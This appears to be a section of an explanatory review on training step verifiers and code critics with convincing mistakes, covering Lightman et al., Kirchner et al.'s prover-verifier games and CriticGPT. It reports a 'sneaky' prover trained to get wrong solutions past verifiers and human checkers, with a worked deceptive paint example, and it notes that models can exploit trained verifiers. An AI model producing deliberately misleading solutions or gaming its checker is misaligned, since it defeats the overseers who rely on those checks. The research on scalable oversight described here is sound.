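Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label solutions step by step. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. For example, if a solution turned 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) into 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, a worker would mark that line as negative. In nearly all of the data, workers stopped labelling a solution at its first negative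 step.

The verifier learned to predict these labels. It scores a whole solution by multiplying together the probabilities it gives that each step is correct. Five steps at 0.99 give 0.95, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.19.

After a small first phase, the researchers collected labels in ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and the current verifier scored them. Workers mainly received the highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer ("convincing wrong-answer solutions"). If the automatic answer check was right, the verifier had misjudged at least one step in each of these. The researchers then retrained the verifier on all the labels. The training data followed the current verifier's weaknesses, as it does when people write questions to fool a model, but here a search found the examples.

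The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 13% of the solutions from the ten rounds reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution usually begins with several correct steps. Training a verifier on whole solutions from this set could teach it to reject nearly everything, so Lightman and colleagues avoided it. With step labels, the wrong solutions also provided many examples of correct steps.

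On 500 test problems, the step verifier picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. It did much better than a majority vote, while a verifier trained on final answers did only slightly better. The step verifier's lead grew as the number of candidate solutions increased. However, the two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so this result doesn't separate the effect of step labels from the effect of choosing convincing mistakes.

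### How much the selection saved

To separate the effect of step labels from the effect of selecting which solutions to label, Lightman and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which their large step verifier replaced the human labellers. When all verifiers were trained on the same solutions, those trained with step labels did better than those trained with whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Step labels were therefore useful even without special selection of solutions.

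To test selection, the researchers first trained a small verifier on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. For labelling, they chose 80% of the solutions from the most convincing ones with wrong answers. The other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong, which kept the set from being too one-sided. The researchers estimate that labelling solutions chosen this way was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones.

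That figure comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the labels came from a model that itself makes mistakes. The largest selected set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Lightman and colleagues suspect it had too little variety. They also tried retraining the small verifier as labels came in, but training became unstable and the resulting verifiers were no better. The experiment therefore supports choosing convincing mistakes, but not the repeated retraining they had used with human labels.

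They also tested the large verifiers on recent exams that the models could not have seen. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Verifier trained on final answers | Verifier trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
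| AMC 10 and 12 (competition maths) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224.) The step verifier's training carried over to chemistry and physics, although those problems were also calculations with checkable answers. On three of the four exams, the verifier trained on final answers did worse than a vote. The two verifiers differed both in their labels and in how their training solutions were selected, so we can't tell from the table whether training on convincing mistakes improved transfer.

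### A helpful writer and a sneaky one

Lightman and colleagues relied on the convincing mistakes their solution writer happened to make, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a writer to make them. They used one large model in two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that a much smaller verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role, it had to get wrong ones accepted. The researchers used school maths problems with known answers, with separate problems for the writer and the verifier.

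In each round, the verifier trained first, on pairs of solutions to the same problem. If its scores are *V*₊ for a right solution and *V*₋ for a wrong one, the main part of its loss is

−log σ(*V*₊ − *V*₋),

with σ as defined earlier. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 when the right solution leads by 2 points and 2.13 when the wrong one does. The verifier started afresh each time, but its training solutions came from a mixture of the original writer and the writers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

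The writer then trained by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above the average for its problem and role, and the reward for one that does not score above average.

| Role | Solution | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | 0.8 above average | 0.8 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 0.8 above average | 0.8 |
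| Sneaky | Right | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Either | Either | Average or below | −1 |

In one sneaky solution from late in training, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each person pays $100. The only mistake is the quotient, which should be 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75. Sneaky solutions from early in training were often nonsense, including one that looked for clues in the meaning of the word "lemonade".

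### Did the verifier and human checkers improve?

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new writers solely to fool them. Over five rounds, these attackers generally needed more training to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the writer's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

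The verifiers also got better at picking a right solution from a set in which half the solutions were right. But each verifier judged solutions by the writer from its own round, so clearer solutions may account for some of the gain. Both tests measure only how a verifier ranks solutions, so they don't show how many right solutions it would reject if a developer required a minimum score.

Convincing wrong solutions are useful for training a verifier only if the right ones resemble them. If the game's helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can tell them apart without checking the mathematics, much as a caption model can recognize an altered caption from its wording. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by having a very small model predict whether each solution's writer was helpful or sneaky. Its predictions were almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to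 chance in the last. When they tried a reward that put correctness ahead of a high score, the two styles stayed easy to distinguish, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

Training made the helpful writer's solutions easier for people to check and the misleading writer's solutions harder. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful writer's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were right. A writer trained only for right answers solved still more problems, but contractors found its solutions much harder to judge.

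Contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. That result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could be part of the reason. If the result holds, a training method that produces useful negative examples for verifiers also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

The helpful writer's loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite those solutions so they are easy to check.

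### Inserting bugs to train a critic

Code often has no single final answer to compare, so it is harder to find wrong examples automatically. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that a current critic, a model that comments on faults, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

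Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used their ratings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors agree on which critique was better. A version trained only on unaltered code did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The inserted bugs may therefore have helped both by making the ratings more reliable and by giving the critic harder cases.

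CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. On bugs ChatGPT had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and tended not to mention kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Like the people who wrote questions to fool BERT, the contractors who inserted the bugs determined which weaknesses the training covered.

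### False alarms

CriticGPT reported invented bugs and trivial faults more often than human reviewers, but less often than ChatGPT. For instance, at least one of its comments on a short encryption program written by a person described a problem that did not exist. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the rate of such comments fell but stayed above that of human reviewers.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by sampling 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

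*r* + λ*h*,

where *r* is the score from a model trained on the contractors' ratings and *h* is the number of passages that the critique comments on. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. The researchers do not know which setting would be best for training other models.

Most of CriticGPT's training programs contained a bug, so assuming that every program was faulty would usually have been right. Contractors marked down critiques that invented faults, which probably helped limit this tendency. The main tests also used programs with known bugs, so they measured how often the critic added a false complaint about a faulty program, but not how often it would find fault with a correct one.

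The critic's abilities transferred somewhat beyond code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the contractors reviewed only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques pointed them to possible problems.

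The critic was less useful on difficult competition programs. Contractors received two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find difficult pairs, and a single critique usually did not identify the bug.

### Making mistakes automatically

Having people label each step of a solution is expensive, so recent work tries to produce the labels automatically. A common method has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. According to *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), this method gives developers little control over the type or position of the errors in the data. The paper instead uses symbolic checks to build solutions whose first mistake is at a known place.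 It notes that verifiers still have difficulty locating the first error.

*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses a verifier to select wrong solutions that the solution writer is confident about and that are close to a good one. It then trains the writer to prefer better solutions. This training can only correct faults that the verifier detects, and the verifier would accept a solution like the one that answers 56 in the kennel example.

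Evidence on transfer to harder problems is less encouraging than the exam results above. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found existing step verifiers typically failed on maths harder than GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticize each step did better. A verifier may therefore transfer to a new subject at a familiar level of difficulty but still fail on harder problems in its own subject.

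A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the right answer to a counting problem is 48 and a solution gives 54. A verifier without special training marked the solution as incorrect, but its explanation gave 54 as the correct count. A test that checks only verdicts would count this as a success, even though the feedback would lead the solver back to the same mistake.

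### Right solutions that look wrong

A verifier that checks every step can reject a correct solution by misjudging any one of them. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, a correct solution of five steps passes 90% of the time, but one of 20 steps passes only 67% of the time. The product score used by Lightman and colleagues has a similar effect, since it falls with every step that the verifier gives less than a 100% probability of being correct. An unusual solution may be more likely to fail, both because it is longer and because it contains steps that are rare in the verifier's training data.

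*Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a solution writer that cannot recover once a verifier has rejected a correct step. The system must then either accept a wrong step or eventually say "I don't know". The verifier's error can therefore turn a solvable problem into an abstention, and better rewards for the solution writer would not fix that.

One possible safeguard is to check the verifier's work. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model review each verdict for mistakes the verifier missed and correct steps it marked wrong. Another safeguard is to replace the verifier with a program when the task allows it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that models can learn to exploit a trained step verifier just as they exploit one that judges whole answers.

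The kennel problem shows why a verifier's training set also needs unusual right solutions. The wrong solution, which answers 56, calculates that one shepherd eats 35 kg a week and one bulldog 21 kg, then adds the two. A right solution can begin with the same two lines, then multiply each amount by the number of dogs before adding, to get 3 × 35 + 2 × 21 = 147. If all the right solutions in the training set begin with the daily total, a verifier that has learned to reject the wrong solution may also reject this right one. Step labels reduce this risk by marking the shared lines as correct, but the verifier still has to learn that the wrong solution fails because it doesn't multiply by the number of dogs.
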